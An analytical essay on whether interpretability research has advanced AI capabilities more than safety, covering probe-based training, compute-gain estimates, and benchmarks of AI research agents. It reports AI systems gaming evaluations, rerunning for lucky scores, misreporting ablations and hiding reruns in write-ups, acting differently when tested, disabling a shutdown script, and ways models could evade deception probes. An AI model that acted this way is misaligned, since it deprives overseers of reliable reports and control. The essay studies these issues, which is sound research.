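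RLFR is the first published result of what Goodfire calls intentional design. Goodfire's *Intentionally designing the future of AI* predicts that the same approach will align training with people's intentions and let models learn from much less data. In its example, a model trains on mathematics solutions written in pirate speech. An SAE splits the resulting change to the model into recognisable parts, and the developer keeps the mathematics and discards the pirate speech. The essay says Goodfire does not aim to build general superintelligence, but wants to speed up alignment methods because others seem to be racing to build it. Because Goodfire wants more efficient learning as well as better alignment, a capability gain from this work would not strictly be an externality. It would still come directly from interpretability researchers, which is rarer than a gain from engineers analysing their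 own models.

### Training on the signal you monitor

Critics call training on interpretability signals "the most forbidden technique". Suppose a developer trains a model to lower its score on a probe that detects deception. The model might become less deceptive, or it might represent deception in a way that the probe misses. The score falls in both cases, so the developer can no longer tell which has happened. The model's behaviour would look better, but the probe would be less useful as a safety monitor.

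Goodfire accepts that naive versions fail this way, but says that its frozen copy prevents the failure. The reward probes don't read the policy's own activations during training, so the policy can raise its reward only by writing different text. After training, the probes chose good repairs equally well when reading the policy's activations and when reading the original model's. Goodfire concludes that changing the behaviour was far easier for the model than changing its representations.

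This is good evidence, but only for hallucinations and this amount of training. Running the probe on a frozen copy doesn't stop the policy from learning to write text that fools the probe, so the extra scores and Gemini's independent web searches matter. The monitor also missed 44% of the policy's hallucinations when it ran on the policy's own activations and inserted repairs into the text. Prasad and colleagues say that more optimisation might lead the model to evade the probe. Hallucinations may also be an easy case, because a model gains little from hiding them. If a model earned more reward by deceiving its developers, training would more strongly favour keeping the deception while removing the signal that the probe detects.

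Goodfire's other proposal is to train with some interpretability tools and test with different ones. Training needs tools that take little compute, such as SAEs, while a test before release could use slower and more thorough ones, including AI agents that investigate the model. Goodfire acknowledges that many tools rely on the same assumptions about how models store concepts, so a model that learned to evade one might evade others too. It calls all these solutions hypothetical and says they would need extensive testing before use on a frontier model.

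Critics also doubt that selecting what a model learns avoids the problem. If developers discard the harmful parts they recognise, training can still strengthen harmful parts they have mislabelled or can't see. Goodfire's example partly supports this doubt, because simply removing the direction for pirate speech fails when the model finds another way to learn it. The company says it has better algorithms that have so far prevented this in its experiments. A harder test would be to plant a deceptive habit in a model, train against one detector, and check whether unrelated tools can still find the habit.

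## The size of the gains, and what safety gained from the same research

Some of the gains traced so far are real, but they may still be small next to the progress AI companies make in an ordinary month. The usual unit for comparing the two is compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which a change reduces the compute needed to reach the same result. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) expresses it as a function f(C), where training with the new method on compute C/f(C) does as well as training with the old method on compute C. For example, if the new method takes 50 days to reach a loss that the old one reached in 100 days on the same chips, the gain is 2×.

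### What the Qwen gate is worth in compute

The gate that Alibaba's Qwen team put on the output of attention heads is a convenient example, because Qiu and colleagues compared models with and without it at equal size. In their dense model with 1.7 billion parameters, the gate lowered the loss by about 0.013 nats after 400 billion training tokens and by about 0.008 nats after 3.5 trillion. (A nat is the unit of loss that goes with natural logarithms. A drop of 0.01 nats lowers perplexity by about 1%.)

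Converting this into compute requires a scaling law, typically of the form

L(C) = E + A × C^(−α)

E is the irreducible loss, which remains however much compute a developer uses, and α sets how quickly the rest shrinks. If a change lowers the loss from L to L − Δ, then

gain = ((L − E) / (L − E − Δ))^(1/α)

Gundlach and colleagues measured α = 0.093 in small transformers and quote 0.154 from an earlier study with different data. They use E = 1.9, but that can't be right for Qwen's data, because the ungated model had already reached a loss of 1.82. So E is a guess, and the guess matters a great deal. These are the results for the longer run, expressed as the extra compute the ungated model would need to catch up:

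| Assumed irreducible loss | α = 0.093 | α = 0.154 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 3% |
| 1.0 | 11% | 7% |
| 1.5 | 32% | 18% |
| 1.7 | 111% | 57% |

If E is 1.7, scaling can lower the ungated model's loss by only another 0.12 nats, and the last part of that reduction takes an extremely large amount of compute. The same measured improvement could therefore be equivalent to using 3% more compute or to more than doubling it, depending on E.

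The two ungated runs rule out most of the values in the table. Both used the same model size, so the longer run took 8.75 times as much compute, and its loss was 0.193 nats lower. That drop implies an E of about 0.96 if α is 0.093, and about 1.33 if α is 0.154. In both cases, the estimate for the gate is about 11% for the longer run and 13–14% for the shorter one.

The 11% estimate is still rough because the two runs used different batch sizes and learning rates. It is probably a little high, because training a small model for longer uses compute inefficiently, and a developer who could also enlarge the model would need less compute to catch up.

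### From compute to days

Converting 11% into time requires an estimate of algorithmic progress, the rate at which better methods reduce the compute needed for a given result. Gundlach and colleagues estimate this rate at about 2.1× a year for 2012 to 2023, compared with 2.8× in an earlier estimate by Ho and colleagues. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) measures progress with test results instead of loss. It finds that capability rises by 0.297 units a year at fixed compute, and by 0.168 units whenever compute grows by a factor of e, so a year of progress is equivalent to multiplying compute by exp(0.297/0.168), or about 6. For frontier models, its central estimate is 9×.

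| Yearly progress | Time to gain 11% |
|---|---|
| 2.1× (Gundlach and colleagues) | 51 days |
| 2.8× (Ho and colleagues) | 37 days |
| 6× (*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, all models) | 21 days |
| 9× (same, frontier models) | 17 days |

The uncertainty is larger than the table suggests, since the 6× estimate has a range from 1× (no progress) to 50×. Progress also seems to have sped up since these estimates. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) analyses figures that OpenAI published for 13 of its models. The loss on a fixed set of OpenAI's own code fell by about 0.022 nats a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. An improvement of 0.008 nats therefore takes 19 days at the new pace, down from more than four months. This comparison is loose, because OpenAI's improvement includes growth in compute and a nat on code isn't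 equivalent to a nat on Qwen's mixed test texts.

The gate looks much more important when compared only with other changes to the model. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, combined public training recipes and datasets from each year between 2019 and 2025. At the largest scale they tested, better data reduced the compute needed by a factor of 12.0 and better models by a factor of 3.7. At that rate, model changes take nearly six months to produce an 11% gain. But their runs were thousands of times smaller than Qwen's longer run, and some improvements only help at large scale.

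These figures also limit how much interpretability can have contributed through model design. If it deserved a tenth of the credit for the public model changes, which seems generous given that they include optimisers and learning-rate schedules, it would have improved efficiency by about 14% over six years. Data and models together improved efficiency about 44-fold in that time.

Multiplying separately measured gains overstates their combined effect. Gundlach and colleagues got a gain of 7.9× when they combined the changes they had tested, whereas multiplying the separate gains would have given 21.7×. Interpretability's gains probably overlap too. For example, a learned sink and an output gate both let an attention head contribute nothing, so a model that has one should benefit less from the other.

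Compute-equivalent gain also misses improvements that barely affect pretraining loss or training compute. Lorica (2026) points out in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, with much of the difference due to reinforcement learning. A smaller KV cache can make a model much cheaper to run, but it doesn't reduce training compute. The gate's biggest measured benefit was on long texts, and loss on ordinary test passages hardly reflects it. So three weeks is a better estimate of the gate's effect on pretraining than of its total value to Alibaba.

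### The attribution problem

Interpretability also deserves only part of the credit for the 11%, because that gain comes from the gate, which came from an architecture experiment. Native Sparse Attention (2025) had already described a design with a gate but did not measure the gate's effect separately. Someone would probably have measured it before long.

If others would soon have made the same change, a finding only brings the gain forward. Suppose research on idle attention heads gave developers the gate six months early. They would be about three weeks ahead during those six months, and no further ahead afterwards than without the research. Crediting the research with a permanent three-week lead would greatly overstate its effect. This mistake is easy to make because papers record who found something first but not who else was about to find it.

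Secrecy leads to the opposite error. Patel and Han could test only public recipes. If a company's interpretability team found out why a training run was failing, outsiders would see only a better model. Companies presumably have more reason to publish a safety audit than a trick that saves them money, so the public record may make interpretability look more useful for safety, relative to capability, than it is. Gundlach and colleagues can't account for a factor of 6.5 in the efficiency gains that Ho and colleagues estimated. Their possible explanations include better data and many small innovations that their study missed. Some of those innovations could have come from looking inside models, but nobody can tell from this evidence whether any did.

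Small experiments may also understate the most important findings. Gundlach and colleagues attribute 72% of the efficiency gain since 2012, measured on a log scale at 2023 compute levels, to the move from LSTMs, an older kind of recurrent network, to transformers. The transformers' advantage was about 8× at the smallest scales they tested and 352× at 2023 levels. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, asks AI companies to publish data on how their improvements vary with scale. Such data would help here too, because Qiu and colleagues' comparisons stop at 15 billion parameters, and an 11% gain at 1.7 billion parameters could be larger or smaller in a frontier model.

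The estimate for the gate is therefore weak evidence about the rare finding that Chan and Bushnaq had in mind. It suggests that ordinary architecture findings, even successful ones that a major company adopts, are worth weeks of progress rather than years.

### What safety received

In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (August 2025), Potts doubted that interpretability had done much for safety. He wrote that safety gains seemed to come mostly from behavioural tests, adjustments to training and robust software design. His example was GPT-4o's extreme sycophancy. People noticed the problem in the model's behaviour, found the causes through informal analysis, and fixed it by changing the later stages of training and the system prompt. As far as was publicly known, nobody had traced it to particular weights or activations. Potts felt that he still had no example of interpretability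 improving safety to point to. If his livelihood depended on assessing a model's risks, he would rely on adversarial behavioural testing in the near term and treat interpretability as a serious long-term investment.

Potts applied a stricter standard to safety than to capability. He counted informal studies of attention as interpretability when they led to better models, but on safety he would be convinced only if "cutting-edge interpretability" had helped with sycophancy. The difference is partly justified, because the attention studies did look inside models.

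A better candidate came a few months later, before the release of Claude Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic found that the model's rate of misaligned behaviour on existing tests had dropped to 0%. The model had become much better at recognising tests and was behaving well to pass them. When Jack Lindsey's team subtracted a steering vector for this awareness, the rate rose to about 8%. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) describe this as a case in which Anthropic lost its ability to evaluate a leading model and interpretability researchers restored it.

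Their post announced that Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team was changing direction. The team had set out to reverse-engineer neural networks completely, and was disappointed with the progress that it and others had made. It had spent much of 2024 on SAEs and had mostly measured how accurately they reconstructed activations. In hindsight, the team thought it would have learned more from practical tests. For example, it had predicted that probes built on SAE features would work better on unfamiliar data, but this turned out to be largely false. The team now starts with a goal, such as stopping models from behaving differently when tested. It then picks a task on current models that measures progress towards that goal, and tries the simplest methods first.

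The attribution problem applies to these safety benefits as well. The vector that worked best on Sonnet 4.5 came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and SAEs did not beat it despite years of investment in them. The DeepMind team investigated why Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down. The model's chain of thought suggested that it was confused about whether to finish its task or allow the shutdown, and it always complied when a prompt made clear that the shutdown took priority. Interpretability researchers solved this problem without looking at any activations, so the success can hardly be attributed to their tools.

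Safety has gained more since then. In May 2026, *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) described how Anthropic had audited Claude Opus 4.6 before release using tools that put activations into words. The tools revealed cases in which the model believed it was being tested but did not say so, and the researchers corroborated these findings with other methods. In November, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) reported that most methods for making a model "unlearn" hazardous knowledge seem to hide the knowledge instead of removing it, so a developer who trusted a behavioural test might wrongly think it was gone. The paper also found that single neurons were generally better than keyword search at detecting harmful text, but usually worse than classifiers trained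 on labelled examples.

Anthropic's interpretability team had also long aimed to explain fully how models work. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), Lindsey explains that over the past year the team has shifted towards work that could help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that what a model writes may become less informative. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Another reason is that models have misbehaved in practice, including cyberattacks on real people and systems and attempts to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators want to know what a model was "thinking" when it acted.

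Anthropic now runs monitors in production that are built on tools for reading activations. Potts might accept the audits as success stories, but these monitors are so far an extra layer of protection, because Anthropic's team doesn't think they are reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

It is hard to say whether safety or capability has gained more, because nobody can compare an audit finding with days of capability progress. The safety benefits may be harder to replace, since fewer people work on them and behavioural tests had already failed on Sonnet 4.5. But most of the safety benefits are better information about a model, which only makes AI safer if the company acts on it, whereas a faster model saves money as soon as someone runs it.

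### Whether narrower aims mean fewer side effects

Research aimed at monitoring and root causes might also do less for capability than the search for a complete account of how a model works. A monitor scores one kind of behaviour, and that score doesn't show engineers how to build a better network. Induction heads, the finding with the clearest influence on new architectures, came from a general study of how transformers learn. None of the architecture gains traced so far began with a detector of bad behaviour. The DeepMind team's preference for simple methods should also limit capability gains, because engineers already know about prompts, probes and steering vectors.

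Looking for the causes of a model's bad behaviour is a form of debugging, and fixing that behaviour often makes the model more useful. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) describes probes that detect when a model earns its reward by cheating instead of doing the task. Catching this is important for safety, and it could also help developers get more from reinforcement learning, which accounted for much of the progress between GPT-4o and o3. One project that the DeepMind team supervised set out to improve fine-tuning directly. It removed unwanted concepts from a model's activations during training, which stopped the model from learning a misleading cue that appeared in every training example. This method can prevent a model from becoming misaligned, and it could help any developer whose data has a flaw that is hard to remove.

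People can quickly find other uses for tools built for safety. Anthropic used a natural language autoencoder to audit Opus 4.6, and Vitenko used the same kind of tool to shorten a model's reasoning.

The search for a complete account has had few such uses so far, mainly because it has made little progress. SAEs attracted a great deal of effort but contributed little to the efficiency gains in architecture and compression. If the search succeeded, Bushnaq's argument for large gains would apply. So the narrower research probably has smaller side effects that arrive sooner, mostly in the later stages of training, while the broader search has a low chance of a much larger side effect. Which is worse depends on how likely one thinks a complete account is.

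Commenters on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* disagreed about whether curiosity or practical aims had done more to speed up AI in the past. One defended open-ended research, arguing that Newton could not have predicted the uses of mechanics. Another asked whether such curiosity hadn't also driven AI progress. The first replied that early AI researchers had tried to understand cognition, and that the rise of deep learning could be seen as the field setting this aside to optimise measurable results. If that is right, judging interpretability by its scores on practical tasks makes it more like the research that sped AI up. But the first commenter admitted that it is easy to fit history to such a theory after the fact.

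Practical tests may also filter out valuable research. *The pragmatic interpretability trap*, a critique of the new approach, argues that research on model internals has to compete with methods that ignore them and need fewer resources, so work survives by outperforming those methods rather than by producing understanding. This could reduce the capability gains that arise as side effects of basic discoveries, but safety would lose those discoveries too.

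Some researchers think the field is giving up on a complete account too early. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata, who works at Goodfire, returned to InceptionV1, an image classifier whose last layer had almost no easily interpretable neurons. With ordinary architecture improvements, and no change in size or training data, 99–100% of the neurons in that layer became easy to interpret. Engineers had introduced those improvements to help deep networks learn, so in this case capability research helped interpretability. Cammarata argues that researchers can study a network's neurons and circuits directly, without first training an SAE to untangle them, and wants AI agents to run the experiments in large numbers.

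## How well AI agents do interpretability research now

Cammarata's plan depends on AI agents that can run interpretability experiments and read the results correctly. Several groups tested this ability in 2026 using research agents, which are AI systems that design, run and interpret experiments with little human direction. Companies have released stronger models since most of these tests, so the scores probably understate what agents can do now.

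### Finding one feature among 131,072

*SAEScientist-Bench* (Tan, He and colleagues, 2026) tested ten agents on the same 20 concepts, including cats, the Portuguese language and clinical symptoms. For each concept, an agent had to pick one of the 131,072 features that an SAE had learned from a layer of Google's Gemma 2 9B. The agent could write up to 64 texts at a time and either see which features responded most strongly to them or measure the responses of particular features. The benchmark then used three scores to compare the agent's choice with an expert reference, a feature from the public catalogue Neuronpedia.

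The rank score depends on where a feature comes when one sorts the whole dictionary by response to texts about the concept:

Rank = 100 × 2r_exp / (r_agent + r_exp)

where r is the average position of each feature. If the reference comes 5th on average and the agent's feature 15th, the agent scores 50. The selectivity score is 100 × (2p − 1), where p is the chance that a text about the concept activates the feature more than a control text does. For the steering score, the researchers steer Gemma with the feature, and GPT-4o rates from 0 to 4 how strongly the concept appears in the output. The score is the improvement over the better of two controls, no steering and a random direction, as a percentage of the 4-point scale.

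| | Rank | Selectivity | Steering | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert reference | 100.0 | 98.9 | 57.8 | 85.6 |
| Kimi K3 | 74.3 | 92.9 | 30.3 | 65.8 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 75.4 | 91.9 | 29.0 | 65.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 73.5 | 92.0 | 29.7 | 65.0 |
| Grok 4.6 | 67.2 | 90.1 | 31.5 | 62.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 51.7 | 90.0 | 30.2 | 57.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 46.9 | 83.4 | 20.5 | 50.3 |

The other four agents, Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.8 Flash, GPT-5.5 and GLM-5.2, averaged between 52.3 and 62.6.

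The agents came close to the experts on selectivity. Kimi K3's features ranked a text about the concept above a control text about 96% of the time, compared with more than 99% for the reference. On steering, the best agent scored little more than half as high as the reference. Tan and colleagues conclude that agents have trouble finding features with a causal effect.

That conclusion seems too harsh, because the agents' only tool measured how features respond to text. They couldn't test steering before submitting an answer, but at least some of the reference features came from public steering presets. Arad and colleagues had already found that few features are good at both detecting a concept and producing it, so a feature chosen because it detects a concept well will often steer badly. A person with the same tool might not have done much better.

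The average also depends on the weight given to rank. For Portuguese, GPT-5.6 Sol chose a feature that separated the texts perfectly and steered slightly better than the reference (88.8 against 85.0). But the feature responds weakly, and its average position was about 50 times further down the list than the reference's, so it scored 4.0 on rank and 64.2 overall. It would have worked as well as the reference for most purposes.

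In other failures, the agents misread the evidence. Claude Opus 5 tested its candidate for a Portuguese feature on matching sentences in Portuguese, Spanish and English. The feature responded more to the English sentence (4.5) than to the Portuguese one (3.8), but Opus 5 submitted it anyway. GLM-5.2 chose a feature for clinical symptoms that responded strongly to a medical history containing no symptoms, and dismissed that response as negligible in its report. Opus 5 did very well on the cat task. It noticed that a promising candidate also responded to "Copycat killer" and "Catalytic converter", worked out that the feature detected the letters "cat", and switched to the reference feature.

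Agents that searched more didn't reliably score higher. Opus 5 tested about 80 features per concept, while Kimi K3 tested about 32 and used half as many texts, and their average scores were almost the same. More generally capable models did tend to score higher (the rank correlation between this benchmark and a broad index of model intelligence was 0.80), so newer models would probably do better. But the benchmark covers only a small part of interpretability research. The agents were given a trained SAE and a named concept, whereas a researcher who suspects that something is wrong with a model often has to work out what to look for.

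### Explaining circuits that people had already explained

An agent's explanation of a single feature is easy to grade because one can measure what the feature does, but an explanation of a circuit is harder to grade. In March 2026, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues tried to grade circuit explanations from an agent built on Claude Opus 4.1 (*Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*). They gave the agent the components of six circuits from published papers, including the one that completes sentences about Mary and John, and asked what each component does.

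The agent had the usual tools, including the logit lens, activation patching and attention patterns. In each round it looked at the latest results, wrote three to five hypotheses and proposed experiments to tell them apart. For example, it changed the verb in "John gave a drink to" to see whether an attention head responded only to giving. It made about 14 tool calls per component. GPT-5 then judged whether the agent's explanations matched those of the human researchers.

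The agent did fairly well, but so did a much simpler system, in which Opus 4.1 read a fixed batch of results and explained the component in one go. Designing its own experiments didn't seem to help the agent, but the test may have been unable to detect a benefit. Opus 4.1 seems to have memorised the published findings for at least one task and could guess others from superficial cues, so it may not have needed good experiments to answer correctly.

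The human explanations weren't always right either. One paper had labelled a head in Pythia-160M as a previous-token head, but the agent's experiments didn't consistently support this. When Haklay and colleagues checked the head on 150 ordinary texts, the previous token received the most attention in only 42% of them. An agent that disagreed with the label would have lost marks, even though its reading of the evidence may have been better.

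Haklay and colleagues propose avoiding reliance on published answers by checking whether components that supposedly do the same job are interchangeable inside the model. This doesn't solve every problem they found, but it would work on circuits that nobody has explained, where agents would be most useful. *SAEScientist-Bench* avoids some of the same problems by measuring the chosen feature directly instead of comparing one written explanation with another.

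### Nine agents and a weak teacher

Anthropic has tested agents on alignment research more broadly, where they could use interpretability if they thought it would help. In April 2026, Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, set nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 to work on weak-to-strong supervision, the problem of training a strong model with labels from a weaker one. It stands in for the problem of people supervising AI systems smarter than themselves. The measure is the share of the performance gap that the student recovers:

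PGR = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher)

The ceiling is what the student would score after training on correct labels. If the teacher scores 60% and the ceiling is 80%, a student that reaches 70% has a PGR of 0.5.

The 4-billion-parameter student learned from a 0.5-billion-parameter teacher to predict which of two chat answers is better. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached a score of 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days and cost about $18,000.

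This is an impressive result, but the comparison favors the agents in two ways. They worked for 800 hours in total, about seven times as long as two people working eight-hour days for a week. They could also submit unlimited sets of predictions for scoring on the test data, so some of the 0.97 may come from choosing whatever happened to do well on that data. A fairer test is to try the winning method on other tasks. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that the winning method scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code, still double the human result on code. A second method tested this way scored 0.75 on mathematics but made the model worse on code.

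Interpretability had a real part in some of the agents' methods. The researchers gave each agent a different vague starting point, and one of these was to use interpretability tools. Among the methods that Wen and colleagues describe in detail, the best, with a PGR of 0.93, starts by training a probe on the student's activations. The probe needs no labels. It looks for a direction along which the model gives consistent answers when the two chat answers swap places, and treats this as the model's own view of which is better. The method then works as follows:

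1. Compare the probe's verdict on each training example with the weak teacher's label.
2. Give more weight to examples on which they agree, and very little to the rest.
3. Train the student on a sample drawn with these weights.
4. Adjust the student further so that its predictions are confident and don't depend on the order of the answers.
5. Repeat with 16 random seeds and combine the results.

Another method, which scored 0.75, checks whether the teacher's label can be predicted from the student's internal representation of an example, and trains only on the half of the data that fits best. Three methods that use outputs or training losses scored 0.78, 0.68 and 0.62. These results are mildly encouraging for interpretability, but they are a few selected examples, and the probe is only one part of the method that scored 0.93. People had also invented this kind of probe several years earlier,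 so the agents were applying an existing interpretability technique. The result was a more accurate model, which is as much a capability gain as a safety one.

None of this has yet worked in a production system. Wen and colleagues adapted one of the agents' methods to Claude Sonnet 4, and it improved the result by half a point, which is within the noise. They suspect their way of reading the model's preferences was too crude. The method they adapted, which had a PGR of 0.78, uses the model's outputs, so the trial did not test the version with the probe.

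The agents also found ways to cheat that none of the researchers had predicted. On math problems, one agent noticed that the most common answer was usually correct, so it ignored the teacher. On coding tasks, agents ran the programs to see which worked. Some agents extracted test labels by changing one prediction at a time and checking whether the score rose. The researchers caught and disqualified such entries, but people had to inspect them, which is hard to do for thousands of experiments.

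### Ten alignment failures

In August, in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner gave teams of five Claude Opus 4.8 agents the more practical job of training away ten bad behaviours, such as deception, sycophancy and compliance with jailbreaks, in open models with 2 to 7 billion parameters. Each attempt had about 30 minutes on one chip, and the agents could not copy behaviour from a stronger model. They produced 1,601 methods. For all ten behaviours, the leading method also improved scores on a benchmark the agents had never seen, and the methods worked on models up to 4.7 times larger.

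For comparison, 28 safety researchers had up to eight hours each to propose methods for the same benchmarks. The best agent method beat the best human idea on all seven failures the researchers worked on, after about six hours of searching on average. On deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap to a perfect score and the human proposals 20%, but the human figure is an average across proposals. The agents' best method was only 20% better than the best human one, and both were based on training the model to answer under pressure as it does without pressure. The researchers also couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results, while each agent result was the best of roughly 150 attempts.

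The agents mostly refined published methods. For sycophancy, 98% of their proposals trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, an approach from 2023. Their interpretability work also built on published methods, and about 24% of all methods used activation steering. To defend against jailbreaks, agents combined ordinary safety training with changes to the refusal direction that researchers found in 2024. For sycophancy, they steered the model while it wrote its own training examples, which gave cleaner examples than prompting did.

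It isn't clear how much the steering contributed, because Chen and colleagues didn't test the agents without access to activations. To see which parts of the set-up mattered, they removed the shared forum, literature review and internet access. Removing the forum or the review seemed to hurt performance, though they ran each condition only once. If the literature review matters that much, published interpretability findings may be more useful to agents than their own experiments, at least for problems people have already studied.

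The fixes tended to make the models somewhat less capable. Scores on following precise instructions fell for all ten winning methods, by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them. The study's safeguard did not reject these methods because its samples were too small to reliably detect drops of less than about 11 to 13 points. In a longer experiment on two larger models, nearly all the methods the researchers rejected made the model refuse too many harmless requests. On the 72-billion-parameter model, this was true of every rejected method that outscored the winner.

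A monitor found cheating in 39 of the 1,601 attempts, mostly agents retraining the same method to get a higher score by chance. None of these attempts became a reported result. Chen and colleagues note that their agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection.

They also had Claude Sonnet 5 work on an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 found a set of about 2,400 training examples that closed 65% of the safety gap, compared with 72% for the released model after Anthropic's full alignment training. The agent could change only the training data, so it couldn't edit a refusal direction or steer the finished model. Interpretability therefore contributed little or nothing to the agent's most commercially relevant success.

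### Inventing a better training method

Agents look much weaker when they have to match a good human idea for improving models. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes InnovationEval, a test in which the research group Epoch AI gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each 3,000 hours of chip time to invent a method for the later stages of training. The goal was to match SDPO, a recently published technique in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Neither agent had seen the SDPO paper.

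Fable 5 made no real improvement. Sol achieved 35% of SDPO's gain, apparently by adapting existing methods, but its version ran so much slower that it achieved only 15% in the same running time. Both agents reran nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" and barely mentioned them in its write-up, and Sol left them out. Someone who read only the write-ups would have thought both agents had succeeded.

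Owen and Bye also tried GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, newer models that had probably seen the SDPO paper in training. Astra got the highest score by partly reimplementing SDPO, without saying so, but still fell short of the original result. Fable 5.1 started to implement SDPO but gave up after several failed experiments. Carrying out an idea therefore seems difficult for agents too, even when they know it works.

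The 97% in April and the 15% in October come from very different comparisons. In April, people had a week to tune existing methods on a small model, and an agent could test an idea within hours. InnovationEval compared agents with SDPO, a published success, starting from a strong baseline. Most human researchers who try to invent a training method don't produce something that good either. InnovationEval also used only one innovation, so the 15% could have been quite different with another paper as the target.

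Neither figure is directly comparable to the scores on *SAEScientist-Bench*. The best agent there got 77% of the expert average, but it was searching a finished list for something that someone had already found. The scores therefore don't show that agents are five times better at interpretability than at improving models. A closer match for InnovationEval would require agents to invent a tool as useful as the SAE, which none of these tests does.

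### Agents at work in OpenAI and Anthropic

Companies can use agents that still need human help. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reports that by mid-August its research organisation was using 3.1 workdays of agent time for every workday of human labour. Researchers were running more experiments than before, though OpenAI's computing power had grown too. OpenAI considers its agents equal to a research intern, able to do well-defined tasks under direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. But people had to step in at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, and high-level planning made up very little of what the agents wrote.

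OpenAI's second *Research acceleration* report, from November, describes how uneven the agents' abilities still are. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that they completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help. They succeeded on 79% of checks on training runs but failed on 75% of complex programming tasks for inference, which means running a finished model. Many of the savings described earlier, such as those from giving each attention head its own kind of cache, depend on this sort of code, so an agent that finds which heads retrieve facts may still need an engineer to make use of the finding.

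METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gives the best outside estimate of the overall effect. Staff from METR, an independent evaluator, spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. They estimate that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate covers the company's progress as a whole, not a particular agent.

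Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the scores of Anthropic's models on a broad capability index rose 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR wouldn't be surprised if the true speed-up were 1.3 or 3. With models from all developers included, the figure is 1.4. METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. If the speed-up is twofold, Anthropic now makes an extra year of progress each year, measured at the old rate, and AI is responsible for nearly ten months of it. If the speed-up is 1.4, AI's contribution would be a little under four months.

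Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the change, and saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year. Outsiders can't check most of the reasoning, because Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence METR found most informative, saying this evidence could help other developers go faster. In a companion review, METR wrote that Anthropic's models from July had plausibly already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research.

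Agents could double the pace of work at Anthropic and still do poorly on InnovationEval. People at the company choose the projects and judge the results, and agents can save them a lot of time in between, even if the same agents would waste thousands of chip-hours when left alone. Interpretability research could gain in the same way. A person who glanced at Opus 5's measurements would have seen that its Portuguese feature responded more strongly to English.

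## How large-scale automation could change the balance

Agents that misread some of their results can still be useful if a company runs enough of them and checks their findings. Interpretability would then no longer be a small field compared with capabilities research, which in 2023 was one of the main reasons to expect few side effects. But the same agents could also improve models directly, or work on safety problems that have little to do with efficiency.

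### Why the side effects might grow

Many findings that could make a model more efficient have probably never been tried in practice, because the people who explain what an attention head does often aren't the people who write fast code. After researchers described retrieval heads, six months passed before DuoAttention used the finding to shrink the cache, even though some of the same people were involved. An agent that can write training code might try such a change the same day. Small tests are also cheap. In *Neural Architecture Discovery via Autonomous Evolution* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025), agents designed and trained 1,773 small models in about 10,000 GPU-hours, or less than six GPU-hours each. At an assumed price of $2 per GPU-hour, that is about $11 per model.

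Efficiency is also easy to score. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a test that the company repeats with every new model. Claude gets code that trains a small AI model and has to make the code run faster while still passing the same correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 achieved an average speed-up of about 3× in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview about 52× in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach 4×. The size of the speed-up depends on how slow the original code was, so it is weak evidence about real training runs. But the increase between models shows how fast agents are improving at work that a computer can grade.

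Explanations are much harder to grade than performance. *Automating Mechanistic Interpretability*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, argues that automation won't advance the field unless researchers also automate some of the evaluation. Its speaker found that agents sometimes reported ablations that their code had never run. Owen and Bye found that agents can inflate performance scores too. Simple checks can catch some misleading scores, however. Xu and colleagues, for instance, discarded any design whose training loss was more than 10% below the baseline, because it had probably gained access to the tokens it was supposed to predict. No equally simple check can show whether a model has stopped being deceptive. A company that assigns agents to work it can measure may therefore use findings about model internals more for speed than for safety.

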